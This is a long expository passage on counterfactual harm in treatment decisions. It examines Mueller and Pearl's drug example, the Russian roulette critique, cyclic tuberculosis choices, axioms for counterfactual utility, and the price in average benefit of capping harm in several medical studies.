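The men in Mueller and Pearl's objection to interventionist harm come from a longer example that also includes women. In *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022), the drug treats a deadly disease, and the trial gives the same survival rates for both sexes, 49% with the drug and 21% without it. In the survey of patients who choose for themselves, 70% of each sex take the drug. The men's survival rate is 70% whether or not they take it, but only 27% of the women who take it survive, compared with 70% of those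 who decline.

As with the men, nobody who chose the drug would have survived without it. The difference lies in those who declined. The women who took the drug and survived make up 19% of all women. The trial found 49% surviving with the drug, and the missing 30% can only be the women who declined, all of whom would therefore have survived with it. None of the men who declined would have:

| Chance of survival | Women who chose the drug | Women who declined | Men who chose the drug | Men who declined |
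|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 27% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Without the drug | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

In Mueller and Pearl's example, a drug saves 28% of women and kills none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. They chose the numbers so that the harm rates can be calculated exactly, whereas real surveys would usually give only a range. They conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a serious risk to weigh.

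But men and women have the same chance of survival, 49% with the drug and 21% without it. A man who declines the drug because it might kill him lowers that chance by 28 percentage points. Dawid and Senn would therefore treat both sexes alike, unless the doctor also knows what each patient would have chosen.

Mueller and Pearl give another example, in which a drug temporarily relieves pain, and 10% of patients in a trial die with it and 10% die without it. This could mean that the drug affects nobody's survival, or that it saves a tenth of patients and kills another tenth. Mueller and Pearl expect that patients would happily take the drug in the first case, but that those who can bear the pain would be scared away in the second. Yet each patient has a 10% chance of dying in both cases, with or without the drug. A patient who would refuse the drug only in the second case has to care about how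 a death comes about as well as how likely it is.

The harm rate is useful even to someone who maximises the average, because it measures what better information could achieve. Withholding the drug from exactly the men it would kill would save another 21% of men, while perfect information would save no more women. Mueller and Pearl recommend looking for a marker, such as a gene or a side effect, that identifies the men at risk. The harm rate can therefore guide research without carrying any weight in today's decision.

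A harm penalty gives weight to what would have happened. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 2$ and an average effect of 0.28, a doctor treats only if the harm rate is below 14%, and so treats women and refuses men. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, stress that the doctor only has to know whether the harm rate is above or below the threshold. They combine the same trial with a different, invented survey, and the harm rate is then at most 16%. If the drug also never lowers any patient's chance of recovery, whatever their hidden state of health, the limit falls to 11.5%, which is below the threshold, so the doctor can treat.

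### A safer gun

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, argue that such penalties can produce absurd decisions. A player must fire a gun at their own head. The gun has six chambers and one bullet, and the player may swap it for one with seven chambers and one bullet. The swap cuts the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the two guns' results are independent, the possibilities are:

| | Would survive the seven-chamber gun | Would die with it |
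|---|---|---|
| Would survive the six-chamber gun | 30/42 | 5/42 |
| Would die with it | 6/42 | 1/42 |

In *Starting Small*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) consider it worse to give an unsafe treatment than to withhold one that works, and they count a life saved as half of a life lost. Gelman and Mikhaeil use these weights, which make the swap worth $0.5 \times 6/42 - 5/42 = -1/21$, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

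The result depends on how the two outcomes are related. Suppose a computer replaces the cylinders and draws one number between 0 and 1. The six-chamber gun fires if the number is below 1/6, and the seven-chamber gun fires if it is below 1/7. Everyone who survives the first gun now also survives the second. The swap saves 1/42 of players, kills nobody, and is worth $0.5 \times 1/42 = 1/84$, so the player should accept it. If the computer draws a separate number for each gun, the player should refuse again. The break-even point is a harm rate of 1/42, or 2.4%. But players have no reason to care how many numbers the computer draws, because either way their chance of dying is 1/6 with the six-chamber gun and 1/7 with the seven-chamber gun.

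The penalty even discourages swapping a gun for an identical one. With two six-chamber guns and independent results, the swap saves 5/36 of players and kills another 5/36, so it is worth $-5/72$. That is worse than the swap to the safer gun, although it leaves each player's risk unchanged. Watson and Beckers point out that where outcomes are partly random, the harm rate is above zero even for a treatment that raises everyone's chance of recovery. A penalty weight chosen on the assumption that individual outcomes are fixed is therefore stricter than intended. They suggest using the harm rate of an ineffective treatment as a benchmark when setting the weight.

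Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that we must sometimes assume independence. If a model lists every cause of an outcome, any remaining variation is pure chance, which cannot link what happens under one action to what would have happened under another. In the version with one computer draw, the number drawn is a cause and belongs on the list. If nothing determines where each cylinder stops, the independent version is the right one, so we cannot reject independence to avoid the result that the player keeps the worse gun.

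Gelman and Mikhaeil's own remedy is to work out each gun's survival chance first and apply the weights afterwards. The swap is then worth $0.5 \times (6/7 - 5/6) = 1/84$, and the player accepts it. Gelman and Mikhaeil would keep the original calculation where fixed differences between people decide who dies. In their example, an antidote to a deadly snakebite fails for the sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails for the seventh who have another, unrelated condition. The fractions match those for the guns, but people with only the second condition would die with the new antidote and survive with the old one.

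The distinction is hard to apply. Patients who do not know their genes face the same odds as the roulette players. Gelman and Mikhaeil also imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and can arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by 7 instead. These losses are fixed in advance, like the snakebite deaths, but Gelman and Mikhaeil would treat them like roulette because the customers do not differ in any relevant way. So the method requires a judgement about why outcomes differ between people, which a trial cannot supply.

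### Three tuberculosis treatments

With more than two options, comparisons of harm can run in a circle. In December 2025, Sawant and Stensrud, in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, adapted a known puzzle about dice to the treatment of latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cured without side effects) and give invented results for three options:

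| Option | Outcomes, with ranks | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics benefit everyone who would die untreated and everyone they cure. These groups make up 1/6 and 1/2 of patients and may overlap, so between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated. By similar reasoning, between 1/2 and 2/3 do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. If outcomes are independent, the three shares are 58%, 58% and 69%. A doctor who switches whenever more patients gain than lose would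 go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to this rule counting a patient who escapes death the same as one who escapes nausea. Giving harm more weight removes the circle only if the weight is large enough. With independent outcomes, a harmed patient must count at least 1.4 times as much as one who benefits.

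If the decision-maker instead compares average scores, each treatment has one number, so the ranking cannot be circular, but it depends on the score given to each outcome. With scores of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics come first (6.0), then weak ones (5.0), then no treatment (4.2). With scores of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment comes first (6.7), then weak antibiotics (5.8), then strong ones (5.0). Sawant and Stensrud note that suitable scores can produce any order.

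Rules that subtract a harm penalty from the average effect, such as those of Richens and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, are not open to this objection. Suppose a doctor moves patients from A to B, and later from B to C, and each time the average effect exceeds $\beta$ times the harm. Writing $\tau$ for the average effect and $H$ for the harm of each move,

$$\tau_{AC} = \tau_{AB} + \tau_{BC} > \beta\,(H_{AB} + H_{BC}) \ge \beta\,H_{AC}.$$

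The last step holds for both the harm rate and the harm value, because anyone who does worse on C than on A must have lost in the move from A to B or the move from B to C. So if both moves pass the test, the direct move from A to C passes too. Since every accepted move raises the average, no series of accepted moves can return to its starting point. In the tuberculosis example, all three mean ranks are 3.5 and the doctor never switches.

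### Consistency on a larger space

Gelman and Mikhaeil say that utilities based on unrealised outcomes violate the axioms of classical decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, their choices amount to maximising an expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two options, must not rank options in a circle, must keep two options in the same order when each is mixed with the same chance of a third, and must not treat any outcome as infinitely good or bad.

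Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that whether harm-averse choices satisfy the axioms depends on how one describes the options. Such choices can break the axioms if an option is only a distribution of realised outcomes, but they satisfy all of them if the description also includes what would have happened to each person under the other actions. The proof is short because the 1944 theorem applies to any set of possible consequences.

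On this account, the tuberculosis choices are not circular. Taking strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment is a different option from taking them when the alternative is weak antibiotics. The three pairwise choices therefore involve six options, and nobody has ranked any of them both above and below another. The choices seem circular only if one ignores the alternatives and treats them as a ranking of strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics and no treatment.

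Koch and colleagues describe another way to recover a ranking of drugs, by scoring each drug against all the others at once. Each drug then has a single expected utility, so no circle can arise, but the order of two drugs can depend on a third. In one of their examples, treatment A always works and B works for half of patients. The utility of giving A is 1 if a third treatment, C, would have failed, and the utility of giving B is 1 if B works. If C works for a quarter of patients, A scores 0.75 and ranks above B, which scores 0.5. If C works for three quarters, A scores 0.25 and ranks below B, although nothing about A or B has changed.

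The theorem rebuts the charge of inconsistency but does not make any particular utility reasonable, since it applies equally to the utility under which one keeps the six-chamber gun. Koch and colleagues trace the disagreement between the two camps to their fifth axiom, which requires indifference between two situations if the same action, for the same kind of person, leads to the same distribution of outcomes in both, whatever the other actions would have led to. Someone who accepts this axiom has an ordinary utility and will find the number of computer draws irrelevant, while someone who gives weight to counterfactual harm rejects it.

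People often seem to care about what might have been. In a well-known experiment, most people prefer a certain \$3,000 to an 80% chance of \$4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of \$4,000 to a 25% chance of \$3,000. No ordinary utility of money fits both choices, because the second pair of bets is the first pair with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret over the bet not taken does fit. This is evidence about how people choose for themselves, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should choose for others in the same way.

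Koch and colleagues apply the roulette numbers to a bail decision to show that the roulette decision can be sensible. A judge can release a defendant or demand cash bail. Of those released, 83% avoid a new arrest before trial, compared with 86% of those on bail. If each defendant's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. Many people would understand a judge who prefers release on the grounds that wrongs done by the state are worse than crimes it fails to prevent.

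The example does not settle whether the 12% matters, because bail also burdens everyone who must pay it or go to jail. A judge who opposes bail for that reason would still prefer release if bail caused no new arrests. In that case the harm-weighted rule would select bail, just as it selects the safer gun when one computer draw decides both outcomes. An ordinary utility with a fixed penalty for each use of bail matches this judge's preferences better, and any penalty above 1/42 of the value of an avoided arrest is enough to favour release.

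### Counterfactual utilities that data can identify

Some utilities take counterfactual outcomes into account without requiring the harm rate. Koch and colleagues call a utility *additive* if the value of action $d$ for a person with potential outcomes $y_0, \ldots, y_{K-1}$ splits into separate terms:

$$U(d;\, y_0, \ldots, y_{K-1}) = \sum_{k} u_k(d;\, y_k).$$

Each term involves only one potential outcome, so an analyst can estimate its mean from the people in a trial who received action $k$. Koch and Imai had already proved that utilities made up of such terms are the only ones whose expected value data can always determine. The new paper adds that these are the utilities of decision-makers who care about what other actions would have achieved but not about how a person's outcomes under different actions are related.

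That indifference rules out the harm-averse asymmetry. For a choice between two actions, an additive utility always leads to the same decisions as some ordinary utility, so it has the same limitation. The values of treating a person whom the treatment saves and one whom it kills must add up to the same total as the values for the two kinds of people it does not affect. Christy and Kowalski's weights break this condition, because they assign $0.5$ to the person saved and $-1$ to the person killed, which add up to $-0.5$, while the other two values are zero. A decision-maker could restore it by assigning $-0.25$ to each person the treatment does not affect. The four values then follow the formula $0.75\,(y_1 - y_0) - 0.25$, which is an ordinary utility with a fixed penalty per treatment.

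With three or more actions, an additive utility can make the choice between two actions depend on what would happen under a third. Suppose a doctor can operate, prescribe tablets or do nothing, and 70% of patients recover after surgery and 60% with tablets. The doctor subtracts half of a patient's untreated outcome from the value of surgery, on the grounds that only patients who would otherwise do badly should face an operation. If 40% recover untreated, surgery is worth $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$ and tablets are worth 0.6, so the doctor prescribes tablets. If only 10% recover untreated, surgery is worth 0.65 and the doctor operates. An ordinary utility values each action only by its own results, so the untreated recovery rate could not affect the choice between surgery and tablets.

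This doctor can get all the numbers needed from a trial with three arms. The drawback is that the deduction applies to every patient who would recover untreated, including those who would also recover after surgery and so lose nothing.

### Where "first, do no harm" comes from

People who want to give harm extra weight often cite the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Mikhaeil examined this appeal in *The Application Matters*, a May 2026 post on Gelman's blog. The maxim is not in the Hippocratic Oath. Mikhaeil cites historical work by Cedric Smith that traces it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. The American physician Louis Lasagna objected that a doctor who followed it literally would have to withhold important treatments from everyone, since only inert remedies never hurt anybody.

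An older text in the Hippocratic collection asks doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads it as part of an ethic of craft, which concerns a doctor's character and obligations to the individual patient. Statistics works with aggregates, and in 1835 a committee of mathematicians that included Siméon Poisson told the French Academy of Sciences that statisticians must begin by losing sight of the individual. Mikhaeil concludes that the maxim expresses a commitment to respect each patient and is not a constraint on optimal decisions. On this view, statisticians should estimate benefits and risks and leave the trade-off to patients. They could also help more by reducing unequal access to treatment, which would fit the great emphasis on justice in recent medical oaths.

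If Mikhaeil is right, the maxim does not support a harm cap, and supporters of caps need another reason, such as legal liability or a belief that killing is worse than letting die. But the harm rate still matters when patients make the trade-off themselves. Some patients would rather die of their disease than of their treatment, and a doctor who respects their choices would have to tell them what is known about the risk of each. A harm-averse decision would then reflect the patient's own values, and patients with the same record could choose differently.

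### What changes with the reference action

Some of these objections apply only for certain reference actions. In the tuberculosis example, the doctor cycles through the treatments because each new treatment becomes the reference for the next comparison. If the reference is always no treatment, strong antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients, weak ones harm between 2/3 and 5/6, and the doctor never reaches weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud use a moving reference because medicine usually tests a new drug against the current standard. With a harm cap, a moving reference also lets losses build up, since two changes that each harm 5% of patients can leave 10% worse off than at the start.

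In the snakebite example, the harm to 5/42 of patients exists only relative to the old antidote. The bite is fatal without treatment, so neither antidote harms anyone relative to no treatment, and the doctor should use the one that saves more people.

The decision for Mueller and Pearl's men also depends on what doctors are already doing. A doctor with $\beta = 2$ refuses to introduce the drug, because it would kill 21% of men. If the drug is already standard, the same doctor refuses to withdraw it, because 49% of men would die whom the drug would have saved. Two hospitals with identical values and identical patients could therefore keep treating their patients differently indefinitely. Roulette players likewise keep whichever gun they start with. A reader of Mikhaeil's post points out that one can often turn an act into an omission by supposing that a plan is already in place, and that the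 distinction has no meaning where no status quo exists. Watson and Beckers leave the choice of reference aside and point readers to earlier work by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern.

The objection about equal odds applies whichever reference is chosen. Whenever a harm penalty changes a decision between two treatments, everyone with the same record gets the treatment with the lower average outcome, which for survival means a lower chance of living. The penalty also still depends on pairs of outcomes that cannot be observed together, except where the result of one action is certain, as it is for an untreated snakebite.

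## How much average return does protection cost?

Someone who believes that counterfactual harm matters still has to decide how much average benefit to give up to prevent it. The *price* of protection is the share of the best achievable gain that a protective policy loses. This price has a mathematical upper bound, and several research groups have estimated it from medical records.

### The price of fairness

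Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, studied a planner who divides resources among $n$ claimants, such as districts that share a mobile clinic. They define the price of fairness as

$$\frac{\text{highest possible total} - \text{total under the fair policy}}{\text{highest possible total}}.$$

If each of $n$ claimants could reach the same maximum return when the planner cared about nobody else, and the planner can mix policies, then max–min loses at most a fraction $1 - 4n/(n+1)^2$ of the highest achievable average return. Maximising the Nash welfare loses at most a fraction $1 - (2\sqrt n - 1)/n$.

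| Claimants | Max–min: largest loss | Nash welfare: largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | 44% | 31% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |

The max–min bound has a short proof. Scale the returns so that each claimant's maximum is 1 and nobody gets less than 0, and let $S$ be the highest possible total. Suppose the planner follows the policy with the highest total for a share $t$ of the time. A claimant who gets $u_i$ from that policy has $t u_i$ so far, and the planner can bring them up to $t$ by following their favourite policy for a further share $t(1 - u_i)$. The shares of time must add up to 1, so $t + t(n - S) = 1$ and $t = 1/(n + 1 - S)$. The max–min policy gives everyone at least this much, so it keeps at least the fraction

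$$\frac{n}{S\,(n + 1 - S)} \ge \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

of the highest total. The inequality holds because $S(n+1-S)$ is largest when $S = (n+1)/2$.

The worst case therefore arises when the planner can satisfy about half of the claimants at once, while each of the others needs the whole resource. Suppose a clinic can serve either two neighbouring districts at the same time or a remote third district alone. Always serving the neighbours gives a total of 2. Max–min splits the time equally between the two options, so each district gets one half and the total is 1.5, a loss of 25%. There would be no loss if the clinic could serve all three districts at once. There would also be none if it could serve only one at a time, because the total would be 1 however the planner divided the time.

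The maximum possible loss rises quickly with the number of groups. With 100 groups, max–min can lose 96% of the total, which matters for anyone who wants to protect every intersection of several attributes. The loss can also be much larger when the groups' maximum returns differ. In the earlier comparison between returns of 4.1 for each of two groups and returns of 4 and 100, max–min loses 92% of the total.

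### A ceiling on the price of a harm cap

A similar argument works for individual harm. Suppose the policy with the best average gains $G$ over the reference and harms a share $H$ of people. If the decision-maker applies it to a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of the population and gives everyone else the reference, the average gain is $fG$ and the share harmed is $fH$. Cutting harm by two thirds therefore never requires giving up more than two thirds of the gain. A method that learns whom to leave untreated is worth using only if it gives up less than this for the same reduction in harm.

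The comparison has to use the gain over the reference, because most of the raw outcome may not depend on the treatment. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a 5% cap cut the harm rate from about 15% to 5% and the success rate from 0.56 to 0.52, which they describe as a minor trade-off. But their formula for the chance of success without treatment is symmetric around one half, so treating nobody would give a success rate of 0.50. The gain over treating nobody therefore fell from about 0.06 to about 0.02, a loss of about two thirds.

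Two applications from earlier sections, the job-training records and the conspiracy-belief experiment, allow the same calculation:

| Setting | Harm removed | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients, 5% cap | 67% | 67% |
| Job training, cap of 50 people | 62% | 59% |
| Conspiracy beliefs, 2.5% cap | 36% (of the worst-case rate) | 11% |

In the first two settings, the capped policies did about as well as a lottery. The third was the only setting where the learned policy identified people it could leave out with little loss in average return, and the differences there were within sampling error.

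### HIV treatment

The largest measured trade-off in a sequence of decisions comes from Li, Wu and Shi. They applied their harm penalty to the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, which software generated to resemble real ones, with 60 monthly measurements each. They sorted the drug combinations into four categories and used one as the reference. With no penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. The penalty changed these figures as follows:

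| Assumed correlation $\rho$ | Penalty weight $\beta$ | Outcome | Outcome lost | Harm rate | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5.32 | 12% | 12.2% | 54% |
| 0 | 5 | 5.11 | 16% | 8.1% | 70% |
| 0 | 7 | 5.10 | 16% | 6.5% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.32 | 12% | 12.6% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.09 | 16% | 10.9% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4.90 | 19% | 6.5% | 76% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.70 | 6% | 13.0% | 51% |
| 1 | 5 | 5.25 | 13% | 11.3% | 58% |
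| 1 | 7 | 5.07 | 16% | 7.7% | 71% |

Li, Wu and Shi report that weights above 3 reduce harm by approximately 70% with a comparable outcome. For weights of 5 and 7, the reduction ranges from 58% to 76% and averages 68%, so the 70% figure is fair. However, the outcome is 13% to 19% lower, which many doctors would not call comparable.

The loss in average return looks larger as a share of the improvement over the recorded treatment, which had an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%. The unpenalised policy improves on that outcome by 2.72. With $\rho = 0$, a weight of 3 reduces this improvement by 27% and a weight of 5 reduces it by 35%. Every penalised policy in the table still did better than the recorded treatment on both measures.

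The paper does not report the outcome of always prescribing the reference category, which by definition harms nobody. As the penalty increases, the policy moves towards that category and the outcome settles at around 5. If the reference drugs achieve about 5, the unpenalised policy improves on them by only about 1, and the heaviest penalties remove nearly all of that gain.

The harm figures depend on the method's own assumptions because the evaluation computes harm with the same formula as the penalty. A policy that avoids actions with a high estimated harm rate will therefore score well even where the estimate is wrong. The formula also implies that a fixed policy's harm rate changes with $\rho$, unless its actions have the same mean outcome as the reference. Yet the unpenalised policy has a harm rate of 26.8% at all three values of $\rho$, and the rates for random treatment and for the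 recorded treatment don't change either. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains this. If those three rates come from a single value of $\rho$, the percentages for the other two values compare harm rates that rest on different assumptions. The error could be large, since raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 in the earlier example with a mean advantage of 1 lowered the harm rate from 24% to zero.

Li, Wu and Shi estimate outcomes by weighting each month separately by how likely the recorded treatment was. The resulting average measures how well the policy's choices would do for one month in the conditions that the recorded patients reached. It does not measure the long-run return that the policy maximises, because a different policy would have led patients into different conditions.

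### Catheters in intensive care

In Wu and colleagues' study of right heart catheterisation, the loss in average return from limiting harm depended on the assumptions made about harm. Under the 5% cap, the policy with the best average had the highest predicted survival, but its advantage over two capped policies was not statistically significant. One of these was based on the assumption that a patient's potential outcomes are independent, and the other on the assumption that their correlation is at least 0.1.

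A 2% cap separated the strategies more clearly:

| Strategy | Harm rate | Patients given the catheter |
|---|---|---|
| Best average, no cap | Over the cap | Most |
| Doctors' own decisions | Over the cap | 38% |
| Pessimistic or conservative | Much lower | Far fewer than with the 5% cap |
| Independence, or correlation of at least 0.1 | Considerably lower | A moderate share |

The policies in the last row also kept predicted survival relatively high. The worst-case assumption is so restrictive here because it puts the estimated harm rate of the doctors' decisions at 7.9%, compared with 5.5% for a correlation of at least 0.1. Under a 2% cap, a hospital that drew patients at random from those the doctors treated could therefore give the catheter to about 10% of all patients in the worst case and about 14% with the milder assumption. A policy that selects patients by their risk can treat more.

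These estimates of lost average return assume that the catheter helps the average patient in the groups the policy would treat. According to *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), which uses the same data to estimate the share of patients harmed, no randomised trial has proved the procedure's benefit, and an influential 1996 study of these patients raised concern that it harms many of them. If sicker patients were less likely to get the catheter for reasons missing from the records, the models overstate its benefit, and the cap reduces average return by less than estimated.

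### A constraint that changes nothing

Protection can also seem to leave average return intact because it never affects a decision. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a programme for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Each week, care teams decide whom to contact, and whether to phone, visit or involve a clinician. "Harm" here means an adverse event, such as an acute medical episode, whether or not a different decision would have prevented it.

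The method estimates the risk of an adverse event from the records and treats a situation as safe if the risk is below a threshold, which can differ between groups. Basu and colleagues set the thresholds in two ways:

- To equalise coverage, they set each group's threshold at its own 90th percentile of estimated risk, so that about the same share of situations counts as safe in every group.
- To cap harm, they give each group the highest threshold at which the rate of adverse events among its safe situations stays within a common limit.

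A group with fewer than 200 records gets the overall threshold. The policy then learns to imitate the care teams' past choices in the safe situations.

When Basu and colleagues equalised coverage by race, between 87.5% and 88.1% of situations in each group counted as safe, and 1.1% to 1.2% of those involved an adverse event. The estimated value of the policy was −0.165941, compared with −0.165938 for imitating the care teams in all situations, so protection appeared to lower the average return by 0.000003.

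That figure is weak evidence about how much fairness reduces average return. Both policies imitate the same past decisions. Most outcomes are zero, and the model used for the evaluation has few features, so it barely distinguishes the policies. A second estimate, −0.157, has a 95% interval of about 9% either side, so a real loss in average return could go undetected. Basu and colleagues warn against reading much into the near-identical values.

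The cap on adverse events was also too loose to have any effect. It was about 3.1%, two percentage points above the rate of about 1.1% among situations that an overall threshold classed as safe. Even when at least 99.6% of situations in the race groups counted as safe, only 1.6% to 1.8% involved an adverse event. This would explain why raising the method's main safety setting from 5% to 20% did not change coverage or harm.

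Basu and colleagues also used a neural network to estimate another policy's value, and the estimates ranged from −4.3 to 4.2 across the runs. Adverse events count as negative and everything else as zero, so no policy's true value can be above zero. They treat these estimates only as a sensitivity check.

### Where the harm falls and who can predict it

A cap on harm lowers the average gain much less when harm is concentrated among people who gain little on average. In the example with three age bands, a 10% cap lowered the average gain by only 5%, from 0.433 to 0.413, because the hospital could reduce harm by treating fewer of the old, who gained least. If the same gain and harm were spread evenly over the three bands, the best the hospital could do under the cap would be to treat two thirds of all patients, which would lower the average gain by 33%.

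When harm is unevenly spread, the first reductions in harm lower the average return the least. In the nonlinear simulation by Li, Wu and Shi, a penalty weight of 0.6 removed 30% of the harm, by their own measure, and lowered the outcome by 1%. A weight of 0.8 removed 60% of the harm and lowered the outcome by 9%. Because the loss grew ninefold while the harm removed only doubled, results from one penalty weight are a poor guide to how much a stricter or looser policy would lower the outcome.

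The price also falls as records become better at predicting whom a treatment harms. Suppose a drug benefits 60% of people and harms 20%, and the hospital knows these rates and caps harm at 10%:

| What the records show | Gain without a cap | Gain with a 10% cap | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Half of patients have a 5% risk of harm, half a 35% risk | 0.40 | 0.33 | 18% |
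| Exactly whom the drug harms | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |

In the second row, the drug benefits 60% of the patients in each half, and the hospital treats everyone at low risk and 43% of the others. In the last row, the hospital withholds the drug from the 20% of patients it would harm, which protects them and raises the average. Collecting better information can therefore do more to protect patients and raise the average than choosing a different cap.

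### Paying to prevent harm that may not exist

The estimated loss in average return also depends on which harm rate the decision-maker uses, among those the data allow. In a numerical example by Scauda and colleagues, with two groups and three treatments, moving everyone to their group's best treatment would raise the recovery rate by 0.275. Under a 2% cap on worst-case harm, the best policy raises it by only 0.128, which is 53% less.

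Scauda and colleagues also compute priority scores on the assumption that a person's potential outcomes are not negatively correlated, which lowers the highest possible harm of every move:

| Group and current treatment | Gain from moving | Highest harm, no assumption | Highest harm, no negative correlation | Rank, no assumption | Rank, no negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2, treatment 0 | 0.40 | 5.0% | 2.75% | 1 | 1 |
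| G2, treatment 1 | 0.30 | 5.0% | 3.25% | 2 | 3 |
| G1, treatment 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 5.25% | 3 | 2 |
| G1, treatment 2 | 0.45 | 20.0% | 7.0% | 4 | 4 |

Under this assumption, the hospital can move everyone in the first three rows and about 11% of those in the last without exceeding the 2% cap. The gain rises to 0.208, and the loss due to protection falls to 24%. The patients and recovery rates are the same, so more than half of the original loss came from guarding against negative correlation. The true harm could be zero, in which case the entire loss would provide no protection.

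The assumption also moves G1 patients on treatment 0 into first place, ahead of G2 patients on treatment 1, because worst-case harm falls by almost two thirds for the G1 patients and by only a third for the G2 patients.

Scauda and colleagues applied their method to I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that compares several treatments within one study. They conclude that accounting for counterfactual harm may change which combinations of treatment and patient subgroup should get lower priority in further testing. A drug developer who protects against this harm could therefore delay testing a treatment that looks good on average in a subgroup. The analysis reorders candidates using existing results, so the eventual loss to patients remains unknown.

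### Measuring the price in practice

None of these studies put its policy into use and measured the results. The HIV patients were synthetic, and the other medical studies estimated the effects of policies that nobody had followed.

A trial could measure the loss in average return directly by comparing the average outcomes of a capped and an uncapped policy. The two policies usually agree about most people, so the trial would not need to be very large if it randomised only those on whom they disagree. Suppose they disagree about a tenth of the population, and the cap lowers the overall success rate by two percentage points. Randomising everyone would take about 9,800 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Among the tenth on whom the policies disagree, the success rates differ by 20 points, so randomising only these people would take about 100 per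 arm, although the researchers would have to screen ten times as many to find them.

The same trial could not measure how much harm the cap prevented, because it would show only average outcomes. Simulators can measure both. In the driving simulations by Vaskov and colleagues, the least harmful policies also had the highest success rates, so protection did not measurably lower the success rate.

A treatment's average gain can also turn out smaller in use than in the first trial. Wu and colleagues give the example of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. A trial of 1,690 patients found that it lowered deaths within 28 days by six percentage points, from 31%, and US regulators approved it in 2001. A later analysis linked it to a 1.5-point rise in serious bleeding, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. Wu and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to growing evidence of adverse effects, but in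 the notice they cite, the regulator says the drug failed to show a survival benefit. An estimate based on the first trial would have shown a large loss of average benefit from withholding the drug from anyone, but the later evidence suggests that the loss would have been small or zero.
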